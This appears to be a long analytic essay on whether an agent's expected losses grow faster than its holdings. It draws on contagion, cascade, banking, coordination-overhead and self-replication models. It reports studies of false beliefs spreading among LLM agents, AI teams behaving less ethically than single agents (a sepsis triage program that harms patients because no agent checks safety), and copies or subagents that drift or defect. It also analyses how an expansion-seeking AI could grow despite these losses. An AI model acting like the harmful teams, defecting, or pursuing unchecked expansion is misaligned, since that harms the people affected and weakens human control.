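| 12,000 | 1.2 | 31% | 8,240 | 10,800 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 80% | 4,060 | 7,300 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 94% | 1,790 | 3,500 |

The best size is about 12,000 units, a little above the size where R passes 1. The averages barely change if each unit instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing by itself.

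The best size depends on how often failures start as well as on how easily they spread, so it is not always near R = 1. If each unit had a one-in-a-million chance of failing by itself, the best size would be about a million units. At that size, R would be 100 and any failure would destroy almost everything, as in the burning workshop, but nothing would fail in 37 per cent of periods.

R can also stay fixed above 1 as holdings grow, if each unit has a limited number of randomly chosen contacts. In a major outbreak, the same share of units fails whatever the size of the holding. Growth makes a major outbreak more likely until one is almost certain, and the average fraction of units that survive then levels off. At R = 2 it levels off at about 20 per cent, and the owner always gains by adding units. At R = 3 it levels off at 6 per cent, and the average number of survivors falls for a while as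 the holding grows but later rises past its earlier peak, so there is still no best size.

The chance of an outbreak also depends on how much the number of further failures each failure causes varies. Britton simulates 10,000 epidemics among 1,000 people, each starting from one case, with R at 1.5. Infected people stay infectious for very different lengths of time, so many infect nobody and a few infect many. In theory, the disease should die out early with probability 1/R, or 67 per cent, and it did in 68 per cent of the simulations. If everyone were infectious for the same length of time, it would die out early only about 42 per cent of the time. A major outbreak infects about 58 per cent of the population in both cases, so an owner who knew only R could get the expected loss badly wrong.

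One remedy is to harden some units so that they cannot catch the failure, as vaccination does for people. A major outbreak becomes impossible once the hardened share reaches 1 − 1/R. If b is 1 in 10,000, an agent can leave 10,000 units vulnerable however many it owns, so it must harden half of 20,000 units and 99 per cent of a million. Each unit after the first 10,000 therefore adds the cost of hardening one more unit. If hardening works perfectly and costs less than a unit is worth, an agent whose ceiling was near 12,000 units again wants as many as it can get.

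### Thresholds and shifted loads

So far each failure has had its own chance of spreading, but some units withstand one failed neighbour and not several. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studies units that fail once a given fraction of their neighbours have failed. He calls a unit vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. If the fraction is one in five, a unit with five neighbours or fewer is vulnerable, while a unit with six withstands the first failure. A single failure can set off a cascade through a large network only if the vulnerable units form a connected cluster that extends across it.

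If links are placed randomly and each unit fails once a fifth of its neighbours have failed, Watts's condition allows large cascades when units have between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network falls into separate pieces. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that with more links, units resist failure because they have so many healthy neighbours. Watts also simulated networks of 10,000 units, starting each simulation with a single failure, and found cascades in almost the same range.

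*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that an epidemic needs enough links to spread, whereas a threshold cascade needs the number of links to stay low enough. An agent whose units gained contacts as it grew could therefore pass through the dangerous range for threshold cascades and come out safer. It could also misjudge where it was, because Watts found that near the upper end of the range nearly all cascades were either small or enormous, so a long record of harmless failures is weak evidence of safety. The condition for a large cascade does not help much, because, as *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) stresses, it establishes that such a cascade is possible without giving its probability or size.

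Watts's examples include the cascading failure of the power grid in the western United States on 10 August 1996. When a power line fails, the current it carried moves to other lines and may overload them. Suppose, for simplicity, that n identical lines share a load equally and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing by itself in a given period. Ten lines running at 90 per cent of capacity can lose one without overloading the rest, but there is a 0.4 per cent chance of losing two or more. A hundred lines at 90 per cent can lose ten, and the chance of losing more is about six in a billion.

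The larger grid is much safer, but it has spare capacity that its owner may want to sell. If the owner requires only that the grid survive the loss of any one line, a hundred lines can each run at 99 per cent of capacity. The chance of a total collapse is then 26 per cent. The expected loss is 27 lines, compared with 0.13 for a ten-line grid run by the same rule, so a grid ten times the size loses about two hundred times as much. This superlinear loss comes from the operating rule, and the owner could avoid it by giving up some sales.

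### Debts between banks

Banks that lend to one another can absorb each other's losses or pass them on. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares different patterns of lending when a shock hits one of n banks. Each bank normally earns a and owes v to depositors and other outside creditors, who get paid before other banks do. It therefore has a − v to spare. In the paper's main case, a failing bank recovers nothing by selling its investments, and the debts between banks are large enough to transmit losses.

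When n banks each earn a and owe v to outside creditors, the critical shock is n(a − v), the banks' combined spare money. For 20 banks that each earn 300 and owe 290, it is 200. If each bank owes equal amounts to all the others and one loses 150, the others can split the damage and only the first bank fails. If each bank has instead borrowed from just one other, forming a ring, the loss passes from lender to lender and causes more failures than under any other pattern. If the first bank loses 250, all 20 banks fail under either pattern. Fewer fail after a loss that large if the banks form groups with only weak ties between them, because the first bank's outside creditors bear part of the loss.

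*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that banks do best with no links to each other if large shocks are likely, and with equal links to every other bank if shocks are mostly small.

Size by itself helps in this model. With 30 banks instead of 20, the spare money is 300, and a loss of 250 again brings down only one bank. That protection lasts if the largest likely shock grows no faster than the number of banks. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that increasing every debt between the existing banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile. An agent can therefore become safer by adding similar units, but tying its existing units more closely together can make it more fragile.

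### False beliefs among AI agents

A team of AI agents can spread a mistake even when all its computers are working. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how mistakes spread through messages between agents, a shared memory, and documents that one agent stores and another later retrieves. A shared memory comes closest to the case in which every unit can reach every other, because the whole team can read a false entry.

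Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, through six popular software frameworks for teams of agents. In five of them, every agent eventually relied on the claim, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work. In teams organized around a coordinator, the claim reached every agent if it started with the coordinator. If it started with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was only 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in another.

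These results probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because Xie and colleagues placed the claim in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. They also fitted a model in which R depends on the chance that a claim passes along a link, the density of links and the rate at which agents drop the claim. Agents dropped the claim at a fitted rate of at most 2.5 per cent per round, so they almost never corrected themselves. The chance of the claim passing along a link was 92 per cent in a chain but 37 per cent where all the agents talked to each other, so more links may raise R by less than their number suggests.

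Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that R rises with the number of links if every link carries the same exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, extra links make each one weaker and R stays the same. With such a fixed budget, a team in which everyone can reach everyone may behave like the workshop where each machine endangers only four others. In simulations of 32 agents with highly susceptible members, increasing the links per agent from 16 to 30 raised the chance of an outbreak from 27 to 58 per cent when exposure per link was fixed. With a fixed budget, the chance ranged only from 16 to 28 per cent across all the networks tested.

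Niu and colleagues then tested six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, giving one copy a false answer to pass on. An average of 0.67 neighbours adopted the answer directly when each copy had two links, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. One in three exposed neighbours adopted it in each case, so the increase came entirely from reaching more neighbours. In the 12 questions they followed to the end, the answer reached 20 per cent of the other copies when each copy had two links and 33 per cent when each had four or five.

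That levelling off follows from the design. Each copy had its own source with a stated reliability, and only two of the six sources were less reliable than the false report. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so four links were enough for the false report to reach every copy that would accept it. The experiment confirms how exposure adds up, but it does not measure how easily language models mislead one another in ordinary work.

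Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another's honest mistakes. Niu and colleagues calculate an example in which each of 32 agents is right 65 per cent of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. Each agent needs at least 16 links for the vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. If one in three exposed agents adopts a false claim, R stays below 1 with up to 24 links, so 16 to 24 links meet both conditions. If two in three adopt it, R stays below 1 only with 12 links or fewer, so no number of links meets both. Niu and colleagues also cite experiments by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which moderately sparse links suppressed errors while letting useful information through.

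Discussion among agents does not reliably filter out a false belief. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports debates among three agents, some of which had been given a misleading passage. None was trying to deceive the others. The study tested three open-weight models and compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but never spoke. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate when the debaters also decided by vote. Other agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate. They were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other dissenter, but it disagreed with them more often.

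With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than the silent vote, by up to 24 percentage points. True information also spread more than false information in some tests. On common-sense questions, one correctly informed agent gave the group 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit of informing all three, while one misinformed agent did 25 to 28 per cent of the damage of misinforming all three. When all three had read a false passage and decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. These debates used the passages that misled models most effectively, so typical errors should do less harm.

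Passing work along a chain of agents can remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains in which up to three different models revised an answer in turn. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true statements along with the unsupported ones. The result can also depend on the agents' roles. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), chains of agents given one of 21 personas passed on news stories. Averaged over ten subjects, every persona distorted the stories enough to count as lying on the paper's scale, and eight reached its highest grade, "propaganda". On stories about politics and education, some personas greatly exaggerated the errors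 while others neutralized them.

The debates and the grok-4.3 experiment used three to six agents, far too few to show how R changes in a team of thousands. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that R has to be estimated for each deployment, because limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold. An owner of many copies would need to measure how many others each copy influences and how often those others accept what it tells them, then repeat the measurements as the team grows.

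## The cost of coordinating more parts

A holding can lose value without any fire, default or false belief, because keeping its parts working together takes effort. *Coordination overhead* is the time, messages and effort that go into this instead of into the task. It belongs in L(n) even though it is a steady loss rather than an accident. If 20 workers lose 100 hours to meetings every week, the loss has a probability of 1, so the expected weekly loss is 100 hours.

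If each worker spent one hour on coordination no matter how many workers there were, coordination would act like constant upkeep. It can create a best size only if each worker spends more time on it as the number of workers grows.

A steady drain is also easier to measure than a rare disaster, because anyone can count the hours that went into meetings this week.

### A link for every pair

The software engineer Frederick Brooks gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about why adding people to a late software project can delay it further. If each of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are

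n(n − 1)/2

links between them. Five people have 10 links, ten have 45 and forty have 780.

Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and that each pair needs half an hour together, which takes half an hour from both. The hours left for the task are then

40n − ½n(n − 1).

A team of 10 has 355 hours a week left after meetings, and a team of 40 has 820. A forty-first member adds 40 hours but spends 20 of them in meetings and takes up another 20 of colleagues' time, so the total stays at 820. Adding more people then reduces the total, and a team of 81 would spend the whole week in meetings. Meeting time grows quadratically with team size, like the loss in the earlier worked example, and a best size exists for the same reason.

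The result depends mostly on the assumption that everyone must talk to everyone. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible links, not the messages people or programs actually send.

### Queues and consistency

Computers that share a task have two kinds of overhead. They queue for things that only one of them can use at a time, and they spend time keeping their copies of the data consistent. The computer scientist Neil Gunther combined the two in 1993 in what he later called the universal scalability law. It gives the output of N processors, compared with one working alone, as

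N/(1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)),

where a measures the queueing and b the cost of consistency. Dividing top and bottom by N turns the denominator into (1 − a)/N + (a − b) + bN. The first term falls as N grows and the last one rises. Their sum is smallest, and output therefore highest, when they are equal, at

N = √((1 − a)/b).

If a is 0.03 and b is 0.0005, output peaks at about 44 processors, which do the work of 13.6. Doubling the number to 88 cuts output to 11.8, the same as with 22 processors.

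The peak exists only because of b. If b were zero, output would keep rising with each added processor, levelling off towards a limit of 1/a, or about 33. Halving a raises the output at the peak by a quarter but hardly changes where the peak falls. Dividing b by four doubles the best number of processors. The training cluster whose restarts took longer as it grew followed a curve of the same form.

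With five processors, the b term adds only about 1 per cent to the denominator, so a small trial could easily miss it. If upkeep for each processor is a fifth of what one processor earns alone, the best number falls from 44 to 23.

### Layers of management

Brooks proposed organizing programmers like a surgical team, in which a few specialists support one person who does the central work. If everyone reports to a single coordinator, n people need n − 1 links. At half an hour per link, one coordinator could serve 80 workers, who together would have 3,160 hours left for the task, nearly four times the fully linked team's maximum. But the coordinator's week is then full, so a larger team needs more coordinators, who must also be coordinated.

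The economist Oliver Williamson studied what happens as the layers build up, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Each manager can supervise only s people. Each layer carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intended, because reports lose detail on the way up, instructions lose it on the way down, and subordinates have aims of their own. A firm with m layers has s^(m−1) workers at the bottom, and their useful output is proportional to

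(αs)^(m−1).

If s is 5 and α is 0.9, adding another layer multiplies the number of workers by 5 and their output by 4.5. Output per worker falls but total output keeps rising, so this loss of control cannot by itself create a best size.

Wages can limit a firm's size. Williamson let pay rise with rank, but suppose for simplicity that every employee costs half of what a bottom worker would produce under perfect control. The best firm then has five layers, with 625 workers at the bottom and 156 people above them, and adding a sixth layer would make it lose money. If α rises to 0.95, which halves the distortion at each layer, the best firm has nine layers and 390,625 workers at the bottom. That is 625 times as many, because the loss per worker grows so slowly with size.

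An AI system that directs exact copies of itself might have an α very close to 1, unless the copies drift or defect. Under Williamson's model, it could then grow enormously before control became a problem.

### What teams of AI agents spend on coordination

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this overhead in AI systems. It compares 260 configurations, combining nine language models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organizing agents (one older model is missing from two of the task sets). Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A typical team had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the designs that used one.

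| Organization | How the agents communicate | Turns per task | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not at all | 7.2 | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Not at all; a program joins their answers | 11.4 | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Each debates with all the others | 26.1 | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Through an orchestrator | 27.7 | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator and with one another | 44.3 | 5.1 | 45.2% |

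A turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns with the formula

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. For large n, doubling the team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The exponent lies between 1, where each agent's share of the turns would be constant, and 2, where turns would grow like Brooks's links. On a fixed budget, more turns leave less for each one, and Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's capacity to reason becomes very thin beyond three or four agents.

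The formula is a much weaker basis for prediction than its close fit suggests. It summarizes average results for the five organizations, whose teams had one to four agents, so the number of agents and the way they communicate changed together. For three agents, it gives about 24 turns, but the independent teams took 11 and the decentralized teams took 26. The forecasts of 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten are extrapolations.

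Kim and colleagues also measured the performance of two models in larger teams, of up to nine agents. Gemini-2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. Gemini-2.5 Pro, which was better on its own, peaked with a smaller team when the agents debated, and gained less and less beyond five agents when they had an orchestrator. Gemini-2.0 Flash's peak at seven is hard to reconcile with a firm ceiling of three or four agents. These runs are better evidence of an interior optimum than the formula is, but two models are too few to establish where it usually falls.

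The error amplification figures estimate, from the record of each run, how much extra computation came from failures between agents. An independent team's 17.2 therefore does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers; those teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, against 53 per cent for single agents. After Kim and colleagues controlled for efficiency and the other measures of coordination, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance. The ranking still makes sense, because an orchestrator, unlike a program that only joins the answers, can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

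Teams' scores depended more on the kind of task than on how the teams were organized. On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 81 per cent higher than single agents, because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and the effects on operations. In a game about crafting objects, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents.

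The most robust result was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe this threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle. The caution is sensible because their full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance on configurations left out of the fit. It correctly predicted the best organization for 87 per cent of those configurations, but wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three newer models they tested.

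Better organization can turn a loss from teamwork into a gain. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of whether AI programmers can work together, found a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total work. In later CooperBench (2026) results for pairs of software features that two agents could divide between them, a single agent passed 56 per cent of the tests and two agents with shared files passed 51 per cent. Two agents with a leader, a common task list and shared notes passed 61 per cent, though they also took longer. Because these teams had only two agents, the results are better evidence of the burden of each link between agents than of how the total burden grows as agents are added.

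The evidence is thinner for larger groups. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports on an experiment that estimated the group size beyond which agents were extremely unlikely to agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest the researchers tried, could still agree. The experiment measured consensus, not the value of the agents' work, but it suggests that one model's limit may poorly predict another's. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (Dhrif, 2025) reports overhead below 10 per cent of computing time with up to 500 agents, after which rounds of consensus-building began to dominate. The test used conversations generated from templates, so it is weak evidence about real work.

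### The cheapest agent is not the best size

Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. As teams grew, the average number of tokens used per agent first fell and then rose. It was lowest at or near eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other. They call the team size with the lowest average the empirically optimal size.

The size with the lowest average cost generally differs from the size with the greatest net value. Suppose a team of n agents costs 64 + n² in total. The cost per agent, 64/n + n, is lowest at eight agents, where it is 16. If each agent adds 40 to the value of the work, eight agents add 320 and cost 128, for a net value of 192. Twenty agents cost more per agent, but they add 800 and cost 464, for a net value of 336, the highest at any size.

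In the actual experiment, the best team may have had fewer than eight agents. Every team was building the same application, and total token use kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Eight agents would be worth the extra tokens only if they built something better or finished sooner, and the token average doesn't measure quality or speed.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator passes work to specialists. It completed 84 per cent of the required functions, against 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an established framework for teams of agents, but it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a separate comparison, it completed 86 per cent, against 82 per cent for the coding agent Claude Code, and used about the same number of tokens but took a third longer. These tests support using a coordinator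 to get good work from a small team, but they did not vary the number of agents, so they don't show whether token use and running time would stay under control in a large one.

### When checking is nobody's job

A team can also save effort where it shouldn't. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically, even though developers had trained each model to follow ethical rules. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

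In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals with the available patients, so they had to choose between them. Some runs used a single agent, and the others used a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

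With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or of a team on a different task, would therefore have been a poor predictor of a team's performance.

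Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Although each team had nine agents who could do these things, the Mythos Preview teams tested the program and noticed the harm less often than single agents did. When they did notice it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer had a module to finish, and no module covered the safety of the whole program. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task, where they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

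Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The lead made testing and repairs more likely, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own modules.

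Brooks's formula would miss this loss, because fewer messages could make it worse. The loss may also take little to prevent, since one lead served the whole team. But Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with nine and tested no sizes in between, so their results don't show how fast the loss grows. They also tested only Claude models. And because the two goals conflicted, a team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less on treatment, so the size of the loss depends on how much the owner cares about each goal.

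### Distance

No technology will make messages travel faster than light, so a signal to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) relies partly on this limit to argue that advanced civilizations would stay small. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads through the galaxy and uses whatever it finds, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and focuses on using resources efficiently. He argues that delay, limited bandwidth and noise make further expansion inefficient beyond some critical size.

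Several other arguments support his conclusion. A civilization of machines would no longer have the biological motives that drove earlier expansion. Colonizing other stars would be expensive, and more so if someone already lived there. A state with large colonial forces might turn them on its own citizens. Staying at home would also be less of a sacrifice than it seems, because the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much usable energy as nuclear fusion, which releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass as energy.

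Ćirković mentions the critical size only briefly and does not calculate it. A simple model suggests that delay by itself would not produce one. Suppose that n computers fill a ball at constant density, so that its radius grows as the cube root of n. They work together in steps, each consisting of a day's calculation and then an exchange of messages across the ball, which takes another day when n is 1,000. Their output, measured in computers that never wait, is

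n/(1 + (n/1,000)^(1/3)).

A thousand computers do the work of 500, and a million do the work of about 91,000. Each computer spends far more of its time waiting in the larger ball, but total output keeps rising because the fraction of time left for work falls no faster than the inverse of the cube root of n. As with Williamson's firm, a best size appears once there is upkeep. If each computer costs 5 per cent of what it could earn without waiting, the best number is about 2.1 million. Bandwidth is a more serious limit if every computer has to receive data from every other, since the traffic then grows with the square of their number.

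Some historical evidence suggests that travel time limits an empire's size. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel (2013) studied twenty empires and concluded that they stopped growing at about 14 days' travel from the capital by the fastest available transport. Rome, Persia and the Inca all invested heavily in roads and messengers. Faster transport raises the limit on area, since doubling the speed of travel on a flat map would quadruple the area within reach. Marchetti and Ausubel explain the 14 days by a human need to renew submission to a chief every lunar month, which is highly speculative. They also concede that the British and Spanish empires reached further by sending viceroys to govern distant territories, which suggests that the limit applied more to direct control than to ownership.

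Ćirković acknowledges other weaknesses in his case, calling his two models oversimplified and extreme, the lessons from human history his weakest arguments, and the astronomical evidence inconclusive. That evidence is that we see no empires in the sky, which would also be true if there were no other civilizations. The argument about motives is weak against Bostrom's case for acquiring resources, which did not depend on biology. An efficient civilization with unlimited wants would still gain by using a second star as efficiently as the first.

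How far a civilization spreads also differs from how much it owns. Ćirković allows that a city-state might bring home resources from nearby systems. Its centre would stay compact while its holdings grew, so delay would limit where it did its thinking more than how much matter it wanted.

### Value that adds up across places

All these models assume that the parts need one another. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could build factories around two stars, and their value would simply be the sum of what each produces:

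V = V₁ + V₂.

The two factories don't have to exchange information. The agent can send each one its instructions at the start and have no further contact with it, and the clips it makes still count. A third factory adds V₃ without lengthening any queue or linking the first two. Coordination inside each factory still creates some overhead, but if the factories are alike, total overhead is proportional to holdings, and if one factory is worth building, so is the next.

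This reply is strong because coordination is often optional. An agent that can leave its parts separate will connect them only if the benefit exceeds the overhead, so it need never do worse than the same parts working separately. It might miss some savings, such as when two factories spend years inventing the same machine. That reduces the value of each new factory, but not the value of the factories the agent already has.

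The reply depends on what the agent values. An agent that wants one answer to a hard question, or one plan that takes account of everything it owns, gains nothing from a distant computer until the result comes back. It might stop expanding when the upkeep and extra messages for another computer would use more resources than that computer contributed. Ćirković's city-state suits this kind of agent much better than one that makes paperclips.

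The factories must also avoid interfering with one another and keep making paperclips without supervision. If the agent cannot count on that, it has to send inspectors or wait for reports, which brings back much of the coordination cost.

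## Copies and subagents that drift or defect

An agent that builds a factory around another star has to leave something in charge of it. The manager could be an exact copy of the agent or a *subagent*, a separate system that the agent builds to do part of its work. Either might stop serving the agent's goal. Its goals might gradually change, which is called *value drift*, or it might act against the agent, which is called *defection*. If the agent's goal is to make paperclips, a manager that has drifted might make staples instead, while one that has defected might build weapons and attack the agent's nearest other factory.

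Unlike a broken machine, which stops, a disloyal manager still has a working factory. It can use the factory to make more managers like itself, win over loyal ones or fight them. How expected loss grows with holdings depends on which of these it does, if any.

### Managers that waste only their own factories

Suppose that each manager has a 1 per cent chance of drifting in any year, and that a manager that drifts takes the factory it runs but leaves the others alone. An agent with 1,000 loyal factories loses 10 in a year on average, and an agent with a million loses 10,000. As in the workshop with sound wiring, expected loss is proportional to holdings, so the agent wants as many factories as it can get.

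If the agent never replaces a manager, the share of its factories that are still loyal falls to 37 per cent after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years, however many it started with. The agent therefore has a strong reason to inspect its factories, but no reason to own fewer of them. Each factory does about 100 years of loyal work on average, and is worth building if that work covers its cost.

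### Copies of copies

The quickest way to make a very large number of managers is to let the copies copy themselves. Suppose that every copy makes one new copy in each round, and that a loyal copy's offspring drifts with probability m. Drifted copies always have drifted offspring. If there are ℓ loyal copies before a round, then on average there are

ℓ + (1 − m)ℓ = (2 − m)ℓ

afterwards. The total has doubled, so the loyal share has been multiplied by 1 − m/2. After k rounds it is

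(1 − m/2)^k.

With m at 1 per cent, 40 rounds of copying turn one original into about a trillion copies, of which 82 per cent are loyal. The loss is superlinear because each doubling of the total more than doubles the number of disloyal copies. But each doubling also multiplies the number of loyal copies by 1.99, so the agent never reaches a size where it would prefer to stop.

Upkeep creates a best size, but a very large one. Of n copies in total, about n^0.993 are loyal. If each copy's upkeep is 5 per cent of what a loyal copy produces, the best size is a number with about 180 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best size would matter only if copying were very careless. If half of all new copies drifted, for example, it would be about 375.

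The agent can also avoid the problem by making every copy from the original. Then 99 per cent of the copies are loyal at any size, and loss is again proportional to size. If the original can't make enough copies itself, letting copies make further copies works nearly as well, provided there are few generations. When each copy makes a thousand others, a trillion copies are four generations from the original, and about 96 per cent of them are loyal.

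For a digital agent, m could be very small. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years, partly because computers can correct errors in stored data. The simplest method is to store several copies of the data and take the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in 100 million with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so Finnveden and colleagues would also keep the data in many distant places.

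Copies that have to build their own bodies may drift even if their data is copied perfectly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers space probes that would land on an asteroid, build copies of themselves from local materials and send them to the next stars. Tools that cut and weld slightly inaccurately make worse tools for the next generation, even if the plans in the probe's computer never change. In Kowald's illustration, each generation works 5 per cent less well than its parent and takes longer to reproduce. Probes stop reproducing when they work only a tenth as well as the original, which happens after 45 generations, so with stars five light years apart they never get beyond 225 light years. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years, and the next 100 take 114,000.

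Kowald does not think this decline is inevitable. Living cells face the same problem, because ribosomes, which build their proteins, are themselves partly made of protein. If ribosomes are less accurate than some critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above that level, where healthy cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes. Kowald argues that the builders of probes would choose to stay below the critical level, because accurate probes take longer to build and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would care little about stars that take tens of thousands of years to reach.

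That reason would not apply to an agent that expects to last indefinitely and values a distant factory as much as a near one. Even a failing line of probes limits only how far the agent can reach. The worn-out probes at the edge do not harm the working ones closer to home, so the agent would still gain from any extra probe that worked.

### Drifted copies that multiply

A drifted copy may spend all its resources on making more of itself, so it can multiply faster than a loyal copy, which has to spend some on paperclips. If loyal copies double every year and drifted ones triple, a single drifted copy among a million loyal ones will have produced a drifted majority after 35 years. The loyal copies lose nothing while there is enough matter for both groups, but once the groups compete for it, the drifted copies can crowd out the loyal ones.

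In that situation, one bad copy can eventually ruin the whole holding, as in the workshop that burns down if any machine catches fire. If each copy has a probability q of starting such a runaway, the best size is again about 1/q. The table compares runaways with simple copying errors. The two middle columns assume that 1 per cent of new copies drift but do no further harm, and the last assumes that one copy in a million starts a runaway.

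| Copies held | Loyal if all come from the original | Loyal if copies make copies | Loyal on average if any runaway takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 951 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 905,000 | 368,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,900,000 | 8,900,000 | 454 |

Drifted copies might also convert loyal ones, a form of contagion. The loss stays proportional to holdings as long as each drifted copy converts fewer than one other on average and that average does not rise as holdings grow.

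In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes, because they feared a mutated probe might destroy the home world or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Wiley (2011) recounts their argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* and estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. To keep the chance of a runaway below 1 per cent, the chance per replication would therefore have to be below one in ten trillion.

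The physicist Frank Tipler had already answered this objection in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, so they can design a probe so that any mutated copy fails to start. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number that a computer calculates from data, and it almost always changes if the data change. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes another safeguard, a limit on how often probes can copy themselves, which Ellery borrowed from biology. A mutation could disable the limit too, but a runaway would then need two faults instead of one. If the faults were independent and each occurred in one replication in a million, both would occur in one replication in a trillion.

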